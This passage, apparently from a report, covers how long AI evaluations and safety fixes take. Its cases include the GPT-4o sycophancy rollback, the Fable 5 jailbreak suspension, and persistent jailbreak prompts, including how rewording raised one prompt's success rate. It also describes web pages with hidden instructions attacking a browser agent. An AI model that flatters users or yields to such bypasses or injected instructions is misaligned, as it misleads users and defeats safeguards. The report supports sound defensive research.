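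GPT-5.6 Sol's lag may be negative only because the table counts from 9 July. METR's policy is to publish time-horizon estimates only once a model is public, which suggests that some customers may have had access before that date. If so, METR published on or after the first day of outside use.

Evaluators need access to a model before release to publish findings on release day. METR describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements that it updates. It first connects the model to a scaffold and tries it on a small set of tasks, then runs it six times on every task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. These runs should take about a day, but with repairs and checks for cheating, the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A tester who first gets a model on release day therefore can't normally publish a sound time horizon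 that week.

The same page lists the date when METR added each model's time horizon. For models without a full report, the time horizon is often the first result METR publishes.

| Model | Release | Time horizon added | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
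| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |

These lags are all shorter than those of METR's 2024 reports on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but most are still weeks long. The log dates the GPT-5 estimate to 6 August 2025, one day before the model's release and METR's own report, so its dates are accurate only to within a day or so.

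A finished test can remain unpublished for weeks. METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and published the result on 8 May, between 38 and 68 days later. On the same day, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR hasn't given a reason for the delay, but it publishes estimates only when it is confident in them, and a result at the limit of what its tasks can measure may have needed more checking.

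Some models get no measurement. In mid-August 2026, METR's page still listed GPT-5.5, released in April, among recent models without a time horizon. METR warns that the page is not a complete record, because it has limited staff and sometimes skips releases. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.1, a model with no report on the list. The recent run of zeros therefore covers only the reports METR chose to write, of which there have been just three since November 2025. METR has meanwhile started to assess developers' risks periodically, independently of particular releases.

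A result published promptly may later need correcting. On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a statistical mistake that had affected its time horizon estimates, so readers who had used the earlier estimates had to look up the corrected ones.

### How far behind academic papers are

Academics usually start later than METR and take longer to publish. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how far the models in academic papers were behind the best ones available. They searched a scholarly database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. The study focuses on medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning.

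The researchers measured distance in capability, because two models released on the same day can differ greatly. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scores 150, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model tested from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

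The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. This is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best available model gained about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap is roughly ten months of progress.

The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, because the models in academic papers improved only about two thirds as fast as the best ones. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

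Slow publication can't explain the whole gap, because the gap is measured up to the date of the test. At least some researchers chose a weaker model when a better one was available. In 4,014 papers, the tested model's developer had released a stronger model in the same family within 90 days of the one tested. Most of these papers used GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available. Cost and access may explain such choices, but Gringras and Salahshoor didn't measure either.

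### Most test dates are guesses

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and most papers don't give a date. Gringras and Salahshoor examined the full text of 4,757 papers and found a test date in only 877 (18.4%). For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, roughly the usual time from submission to publication. If the model came out after that assumed date, they used its release date instead.

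If a paper published on 1 October 2025 doesn't give the date it tested GPT-4o, the rule sets the test date to 4 April 2025 and compares GPT-4o with the best model of that day. If the test took place in October 2024, the comparison includes half a year of progress made after the test, so GPT-4o looks further behind than it was. If the paper had tested GPT-5, the rule would use that model's release date, 7 August 2025, because nobody outside OpenAI and its testers could have used it in April.

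| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 |
| 180 days, the study's main assumption | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |
| No assumption: the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score | 3.52 |

The first row also shows roughly how far behind the models were at publication, since it compares most models with the best ones that day.

The last row has the most reliable dates, but its 746 papers aren't a fair sample. A test date appeared in 28% of medical papers, compared with 5% of programming papers. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful to choose a current model. Alternatively, many tests may happen closer to a year before publication than to six months, in which case the interval in the main assumption would be too short and the estimate of 10.45 points too high. The study can't separate these explanations. It provides good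 evidence that the median paper tested a model behind the best available, but the gap could be a third of the headline figure.

Vague model names add more uncertainty. When the only model name in a paper was "ChatGPT", the researchers counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they instead guessed the version from the paper's date, the median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points. An AI model extracted most of this information, and the researchers checked it against a sample of 231 papers they had coded themselves.

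### Trials and preprints in medicine

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) directly measured the delay between model release and study publication in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*. They collected 11,628 records on language models in medicine, published between January 2023 and June 2026. For the 5,775 records whose title or abstract named a model whose release they could date, they counted the quarters from the release of the newest named model to the study's publication.

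The average lag between a model's release and a published evaluation rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the second quarter of 2026. Some increase was inevitable because a model that isn't updated gets a quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of model families, the average would have reached 10.92 quarters. They offset about 56% of the ageing by moving to newer models.

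The median randomised trial, in which chance decides who uses the AI system, tested a model that was 21 months old at publication. The median medical preprint, a paper posted before peer review, tested a model that was three months old. The academic in the invented case published 90 days after Model A's release, about as fast as the median preprint.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials lag further behind because of the models they test, rather than because trials take longer. About 62% of the trials named only model families that developers had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still being updated, the trials were no further behind than other research.

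Trials may well be slow to adopt new models, but these data can't show that their length doesn't matter. They include only 22 trials of current families. The method also measures each study's delay from the newest release of the named family available at publication. If a trial tested the original GPT-4 in 2023 and appeared in 2025, the calculation would use a later GPT-4 release and leave out much of the time the trial took. Slow trials are also more likely to end up in the discontinued group. A team that started with GPT-3.5 in spring 2023 chose a current model, but a paper published in 2025 would count as research on an old one.

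The medical study also leaves out papers that don't name a model in the title or abstract. Only 36% of preprints named one, compared with 69% of trials, so the three-month figure describes a minority of preprints. Half of the trials that named a model family didn't specify the version, which makes those trials hard to repeat even if the version is still available.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, an audit of 40 records, found a similar difference between journals and preprints. The median age of the newest model in each record at publication was 395 days for the 25 journal articles, 56 days for the 14 preprints, and 281 days for all 40 records. The audit used records hand-picked to cover a wide range of subjects, so these medians can't be generalized to the whole field.

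Some papers in the audit tested old models even though the final step before publication was quick. A journal published one paper three days after accepting it, but the newest model the paper tested was about 287 days old. In three preprints posted on 15 July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. Only three of the 40 records clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model before publication.

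### An old model doesn't make a result wrong

A paper's findings about an old model can remain accurate after a better model is released. If a 2024 study found that GPT-4o gives the wrong dose of a medicine in 10% of cases, the result would still matter to a hospital that uses GPT-4o. But citing it as evidence that AI gives the wrong dose in 10% of cases today would be misleading.

Gringras and Salahshoor caution that a paper's conclusions aren't necessarily wrong because it tested an older model. They didn't repeat any experiments, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer one. If old models were making AI look worse than it is, we might expect papers with negative conclusions about AI to have used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive conclusions. They tested for this and found no reliable difference.

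They are more concerned about how papers describe their results. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general, although each study tested particular models. The odds of such a claim rose by about 23% with each year of publication. A doctor or official who reads only such an abstract cannot tell how old the evidence is.

Authors could fix much of this in two sentences by naming the exact model version, comparing it with the best models of the time, and stating whether its reasoning mode was on. Among papers on models with such a mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of the full texts examined specified whether it was on.

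### Papers on AI safety

All three academic studies mostly concern what models can do in applied fields. Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of AI safety papers, although a brief search could have missed one, so we don't know how old the models in a typical safety paper are.

Many safety researchers post their work as preprints, so their lags may be closer to the two or three months for preprints in the other studies than to the 13 months for journal articles in the audit. But those figures come from other fields, and a paper that compares many models can easily take longer. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 study of safety benchmarks for AI agents, used a main set of up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, so even the newest was at least six months old by then. In one check, the study's estimate of how scores on the R-Judge benchmark relate to misalignment fell from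 0.41 for 18 models to 0.23 for a wider set of 25, so a safety conclusion can depend on which models a study includes.

The medical study's only figure on safety concerns randomised trials and other studies that followed real clinical use, which are the strongest kinds of medical research. They made up 0.71% of its records on safety guardrails, compared with 2.5% of all its records on language models.

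Results from old models may also cause more confusion in safety research than in capability research. Newer models usually score higher on capability tests, so a reader can guess that an old result understates what current models can do. An old safety result could either overstate or understate how safe current models are.

A date helps only if readers also know which system the researchers tested. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that researchers who test hosted models report the date of access, the model's exact identifier and settings, and what they can observe of its safeguards. They also recommend recording whether the result recurred after the developer's next update, which may have fixed the weakness.

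## How long does a fix take?

In the cases with published dates, fixes took from a few hours to about five months, depending largely on the kind of fix. OpenAI once changed a system prompt on the same day it concluded that a model was misbehaving, whereas a tendency learned in training may last until the next model. A finding also has to reach someone at the developer who agrees it is a problem, which doesn't always happen.

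### What a developer can do

The table orders the remedies roughly from the fastest to the most lasting.

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Block an account | Misuse by one person or group | The weakness, for everybody else and for the same person with a new account |
| Change a classifier or the system prompt | A known way past the safeguards, or part of an unwanted tendency | What the model can do and is inclined to do, and attacks that the classifier doesn't recognise |
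| Roll back an update | A fault that came with the update | Faults that the older version also has |
| Withdraw the model | Every weakness in the hosted service, for as long as the model stays offline | The weakness itself, if the model returns unchanged |
| Retrain the model | Unwanted tendencies and weak refusals | Faults that the new training misses or introduces |
| Wait for the next model | The same, with more room for large changes | The weakness in the old model, for as long as people use it |

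A developer can block an account quickly once it knows which one to block, but identifying the account requires records of what customers did. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to study bypasses and stop attacks.

Changing a system prompt involves no training, so a developer can do it in hours. For a new classifier, the developer has to train it to recognize what to block and check that it doesn't block too many ordinary requests. A rollback requires an earlier version without the fault, so it helps more with updates than with new models. Withdrawal can be faster than a rollback because the developer only has to switch the model off, but customers then lose everything the model did well.

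Retraining can change what a model is inclined to do. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that OpenAI's own testers found a new class of attack on its browser agent, in which web pages contain hidden instructions for the model. OpenAI responded by training a new model and strengthening the safeguards around it.

The faster remedies do not work on copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. The developer can only publish a retrained version, which amounts to releasing the next model, and people can keep the old copy or undo the repair. Davies says there has been much less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers can change, because the attackers can remove any guardrails. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still use the faster remedies, but only on its own service.

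### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by early May 2025. After the April 2025 update, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI considered this a possible safety problem because many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

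Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports the users' complaints, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports the end of the rollback.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Some expert testers say the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's other tests look good |
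| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to roll out the update |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| 26–27 April | Users complain publicly about excessive praise |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version back, and paying users are due to get it later that day |
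| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed account and promises changes |

OpenAI discovered the sycophancy in GPT‑4o three days after the rollout began, and users were exposed to it for about five days. Within a few hours of the discovery, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. The rollback took about two days. That is fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

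The fix was easier than most because anyone could notice the flattery in an ordinary conversation, and because OpenAI still had the previous version, which behaved better.

OpenAI could have avoided the exposure if it had acted on its testers' doubts, but these were vague. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy (the tendency to please users by agreeing with them), and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in its launch process. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave this more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

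The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI initially attributed the flattery to a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI also uses these ratings to judge such trials, so the same preference could make the faulty version look like an improvement.

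Before this case, the safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception mainly to track progress. In its account of 2 May, it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the trial results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

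These were promises, and outsiders can't easily check how OpenAI now weighs a tester's vague doubt against good numbers. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had to pass a check on its behaviour before even staff could use it, which is some sign of change.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later to comply with a government order. A safety finding triggered the suspension, but Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious.

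According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way past the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon told US officials about this on the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

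At 5:21 pm Eastern Time the next day, Anthropic received an order to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, and they had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, but both Anthropic and the government sources quoted by Axios link the order to Amazon's finding. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that concern about unauthorised Chinese access also played a part, so the bypass may not have been the only reason for the order.

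The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026) reports a similar accusation. An official said the administration had tried for hours early on 12 June to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm that gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model but no details of the threat.

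Anthropic makes a stronger case that the finding was minor. It reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Others with access to the report and those models could check these claims. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders normally ask. If Anthropic is right, closing the bypass did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model.

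Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. But the new classifier also flags more of customers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic doesn't say when the new classifier was ready, but the fix took at most about 19 days from Amazon's call on 11 June. Some of that time went into reviewing the evidence with the government.

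### Whether a weakness stays closed

A classifier that blocks one reported attack is of limited use if a slight variation still works. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defence can learn to block a whole family of attacks from a few examples. It used six known families and three systems, each a language model with a classifier that screened requests.

Each defence started with one successful attack from each family. A language model then wrote 1,000 similar attacks per family, and the most effective defence retrained the classifier on them. After retraining, about 4 in 1,000 previously successful attacks of the same kind still worked. For variants that the classifier hadn't learned from, the figure was about 64 in 1,000. Refusals of ordinary requests barely increased.

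Without the generated examples, the retrained classifier still let through 12% of attacks on average across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% with all of them. Another defence, which used a language model to write text-matching filters, did nearly as well on familiar attacks but much worse on variants.

The experiment shows that a developer doesn't need hundreds of reports to act. But Peng and colleagues measured how well the repair worked, not how long a company would take to notice an attack, test a new classifier and install it. They assume the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards. They also warn that fast repair isn't enough if a single harmful answer can do great damage, and that attackers who know how the defence works may design attacks to evade it.

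The harmful requests in the experiment were also fairly easy to distinguish from ordinary conversation. Fable 5's new classifier had to tell possible attackers looking for software flaws from programmers looking for them for legitimate reasons, which helps explain why it flagged more harmless requests.

Known attacks can keep working for months. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports on 1,405 bypass prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them succeeded about 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these five had been online for more than 240 days.

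The researchers also tried the prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The table gives average success rates for prompts from the 11 largest groups and for a sample of less common ones.

| Version | Prompts from the largest groups | Less common prompts | The same questions without a bypass prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 68.5% | 64.4% | 41.0% |
| 13 June | 67.1% | 61.4% | 41.3% |
| 6 November | 10.3% | 16.2% | 41.6% |

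The June version hardly helped. The large improvement came sometime in the 146 days between the June and November versions, so the table doesn't show exactly how long the fix took.

The last column may look odd, because in November the model was about four times as likely to answer a forbidden question without a bypass prompt as with one from the largest groups. The set included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often answered anyway, but the difference suggests that OpenAI had taught the system to recognise the prompts themselves. As further evidence, Shen and colleagues combined the blocked prompts with harmless questions, such as a simple sum, and the model still refused to answer.

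This kind of repair blocks known attacks but is fragile. In November, the most effective prompt from the largest groups succeeded 47.7% of the time, and minor changes to its wording raised that to as much as 85.7%. Three of the less common prompts still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged. A developer that retests only the most common attacks could easily miss these.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) follows 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, so that researchers can test whether a detector keeps working as attacks change. Because paying people to label new attacks is expensive, it proposes that detectors label their own new training data. A fix that relies on a classifier therefore continues after installation, because the developer has to keep maintaining the classifier.

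More recent retests give some reason for optimism. *JailMeter* (2026) repeated 11 published attack methods on 12 models from the GPT and Llama families. Within a family, the newer models generally resisted the attacks better, which fits the idea that the next model can fix old weaknesses. However, smaller models sometimes resisted attacks only because they couldn't follow complicated instructions, and a larger successor may lose that protection. Retesting published methods also can't show how well a new model will resist attacks invented for it.

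### From the finder to the developer

In software security, people who find a vulnerability usually tell the company privately and give it time to make a fix before they publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Speed matters because attackers read the publications too. *SoK* (2026), a study of how AI is changing vulnerability research, looked at vulnerabilities for which evidence of attacks appeared within 90 days of publication. The median time from publication to that evidence was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026.

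Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for such reports. Another 40% ran bug bounties, which pay people for valid reports, and about 16% accepted reports without paying. Among companies that develop models, only 8% lacked a channel.

A reporting channel may not cover safety findings. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted them as eligible reports. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI said some AI problems "cannot be fixed directly". These are reasonable objections to paying for every report of a forbidden answer, but they don't apply well to a universal jailbreak, which could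 help one user harm many other people.

People may still be able to report a weakness that earns no reward. Google, for example, has a separate reporting channel for abuse risks. But finders have to know that it exists, and they may give up after the ordinary bug bounty program rejects their report.

People who find weaknesses also take a legal risk, because getting past safeguards may break a company's terms of use. Some policies therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI weaknesses, but in only 18% of the others. Policies that mentioned AI weaknesses were also more likely to include a commitment about response times (65%, compared with 31% of the others). These commitments ranged from a fixed period, such as 90 days, to a promise to reply as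 soon as possible.

Reports can also go unanswered. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to five organisations, including OpenAI, and only one had acknowledged them by the time they submitted their paper.

When several companies share a weakness, someone has to contact all of them. In 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which passes vulnerability reports to the companies concerned, did this for two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on many chatbots. Its notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), lists eight affected services for the first and seven for the second. Five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received the report on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. The first group had 50 days to respond before the notice became public on 25 April, and X had 17.

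According to the notice, various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it gives no dates for the changes. The only company statement it includes is from DeepSeek, which replied after three weeks that this was a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and that it would keep improving its protections. The notice lists DeepSeek's service among those affected, but its entry for the company is marked "Not Affected" for the first jailbreak. It is therefore unclear whether DeepSeek fixed anything.

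Testers who work directly with a developer avoid most of these problems, but few finders have such a relationship. UK AISI has found, reported and helped fix attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and has done the same for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen for harmful content according to written rules. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) summarises a post in which OpenAI said the institute had tested the company's biological safeguards every week since May 2025. The institute could therefore check a fix the following week and look for the next weakness.

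After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a bug bounty programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model and said it would have a team monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also began to draft a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to start on preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

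Such a scale could shorten arguments like the one over Fable 5, because Amazon's finding would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right. But people could still disagree about the scores, and a company has an incentive to give its own product low scores.

### Measured fix lags

Some finders and developers have published enough information to measure how long a fix took, or at least to put an upper limit on it. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and an attack that used them succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's summary. The security company Aurascape (2025) reported another flaw in the same product on 4 August, and OpenAI confirmed it that day and fixed it within two weeks.

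A privacy flaw took longer to fix. *Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that somebody who watches encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot can often infer the topic of the conversation. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025, and by November OpenAI and Microsoft had introduced a protection. In a test of Microsoft's version, the attack's score for recognising a sensitive topic fell only from 97.5% to 92.9% (100% is perfect), but the researchers judged that the attack was probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques. The fix lag ends when a remedy is "working", and it can be hard to say when that is, as in this case.

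| Weakness | Finding or report | Remedy in place | Fix lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | 27 April 2025 | 27 April (partial), 29 April (rollback) | Hours for the partial remedy, 2 days for the rollback | OpenAI, The Decoder |
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 1 business day | BrainAI Pro |
| Another flaw in ChatGPT Agent | 4 August 2025 | By 18 August 2025 | Up to 14 days | Aurascape |
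| Bypass of Fable 5 | By 11 June 2026 | By 30 June 2026 | About 19 days at most | Anthropic, Axios |
| Conversation topics visible in traffic | From June 2025 | By November 2025, at OpenAI and Microsoft | Up to about 5 months | *Whisper Leak* |
| Two jailbreaks of many chatbots | 6 March to 8 April 2025 | Not stated | Unknown | CERT Coordination Center |

These cases aren't a representative sample. Companies like to publicise quick repairs, and Aurascape's dates come from a press release with praise for both companies. Several of the flaws were ordinary security problems in the product around the model, which are easier to define and repair than a model's tendency to deceive. None of the cases includes a date for a repair by retraining alone.

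Repair times are much better documented for ordinary software. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes vulnerability reports to companies, gives them 120 days to make a repair and publishes dated notices. In a sample of 1,417 notices, *SoK* found that the yearly median repair time ranged from 96 to 119 days between 2016 and 2026. This suggests that many companies use most of the time they are given. Google's Chrome browser was faster, with a median of 50 days for outside reports from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026.

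Most of the AI repairs with known dates were faster than the software medians, which makes sense for hosted systems. But the medians cover many repairs, including difficult ones, while the AI cases are a few that someone chose to publish.

Both sets of figures also leave out weaknesses that nobody has repaired. In a software reporting programme called Patch the Planet, code owners had repaired 506 of 2,118 reported vulnerabilities (24%) by November 2026. The median repair time for those 506 could look short even though about three quarters of the reported vulnerabilities were still unrepaired. A fair figure for AI models would require developers to publish the date of every accepted report, including reports of weaknesses they have not yet fixed.

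## Are models replaced before their weaknesses are fixed?

Some models are replaced before their weaknesses are fixed, because OpenAI and Anthropic now release a new flagship every two or three months and some fixes take longer than that. But the older models remain available for a time. OpenAI's recent flagships have typically stayed in ChatGPT for about three months after a successor's release, and in the API for much longer.

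A model stops being the newest when its successor comes out. It stops being offered when the developer withdraws it from a product, and it stops being used when nobody sends it requests or runs a copy. If nobody fixes a weakness, the exposure window lasts until the model is no longer used.

### How fast new models arrive

Epoch AI measured how long each model stayed ahead of all others on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. There were 17 changes of leader by June 2026, including that one, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at 98 days.

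Epoch counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error. At the end of the period, GPT-5.5 Pro, the stronger version of GPT-5.5, led with 161.29 points, and Claude Fable 5 had 161.00. Another 0.3 points would have made Fable 5 a new leader, although each score's error margin spans more than 11 points. Epoch says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

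Customers also don't necessarily leave an older model when a rival's model scores higher. The time between one developer's own flagship releases is more relevant, because the developer starts moving its customers when it releases a new flagship. For example, when GPT-6 came to ChatGPT, people who had selected "Latest" were moved to it automatically, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on that model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

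Anthropic released successive Opus models 73, 70 and 42 days apart between November 2025 and May 2026. The table shows the time between releases of OpenAI's general-purpose flagship models and how long each stayed available. The release dates come from Epoch AI and endoflife.date, a website that tracks when software loses support. The retirement dates come from OpenAI's notices, and some are still in the future.

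| Model | Release | Days until the next flagship | Days until it leaves ChatGPT | Days until API shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 98 | 190 | 491 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 28 | 118 | 504 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 84 | Not known | No date yet |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 49 | 179 (from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool) | No date yet |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 77 | 174 | No date yet |
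| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 56 | 167 (planned) | No date yet |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 75 | No date yet | No date yet |

The median interval between flagships in the table is 75 days.

### How long old models stay available

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model in the API. The minimum is three months for specialised variants, and notice for previews may be only two weeks. OpenAI can give less notice if safety or compliance concerns require it. Notice in ChatGPT is shorter, and The Decoder reports that it was 90 days for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5. Businesses and universities can sometimes keep an older model for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

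Retirement schedules don't appear to depend on known weaknesses. OpenAI said it was retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT because few people used them and it wanted to serve its newer models better (republished in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). A popular model with an unrepaired weakness could therefore stay available longer than an unpopular model without that weakness.

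GPT-4 remained in the API until 23 October 2026, more than three and a half years after its release. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 after only 491 days. Among recent models, only those that OpenAI is retiring early have a shutdown date yet, so this difference may not reflect a trend towards retiring models sooner. GPT-5.2 still had no shutdown date on 26 November 2026. If OpenAI gives the usual six months' notice, GPT-5.2 will last at least 531 days, longer than GPT-5.

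Models stay available in the API for much longer than the intervals between releases, so many generations are on sale at once. In late November 2026, endoflife.date listed GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as active. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o still worked, though OpenAI had announced their retirement. An attacker can choose whichever of these has the weakest safeguards for the task. The developer can limit this by putting a new classifier in front of the old models too, but retraining the newest model doesn't protect the others.

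OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model even after its official shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

### What happened to GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and added it to the API the next day, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* reported that a limited group of customers got the successor, GPT-5.6, two months later. GPT-5.6 Sol became publicly available on 9 July, 77 days after GPT-5.5.

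In September, Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that OpenAI would remove GPT-5.5 from those three products on 14 October. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Releasebot has OpenAI's announcement from that day, and OpenAI's list of ChatGPT models at the end of October no longer included GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 remained available in the API and still had no shutdown date in late November. If OpenAI had given notice on 26 November, the earliest ordinary shutdown would have been 26 May 2027, 398 days after its release.

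GPT-5.5 also remains in use for some sensitive work. At the end of October, OpenAI's Rosalind Discovery, a service for approved life sciences customers, still ran on it. A preview version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity is due to remain available until 1 February 2027. Biology and hacking are among the fields where developers worry most about misuse, although OpenAI can check who gets access to Rosalind.

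How long customers are exposed to a model's weakness depends on when they switch to the model that fixes it. Suppose GPT-5.5 had an unwanted tendency that OpenAI could remove only by training GPT-5.6. Customers who switched on 9 July would have used a model with that tendency for 77 days. Those who stayed with GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT until it was no longer available there would have used it for 174 days, and API customers who never switch voluntarily could use it for at least 398.

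### When the repair comes too late

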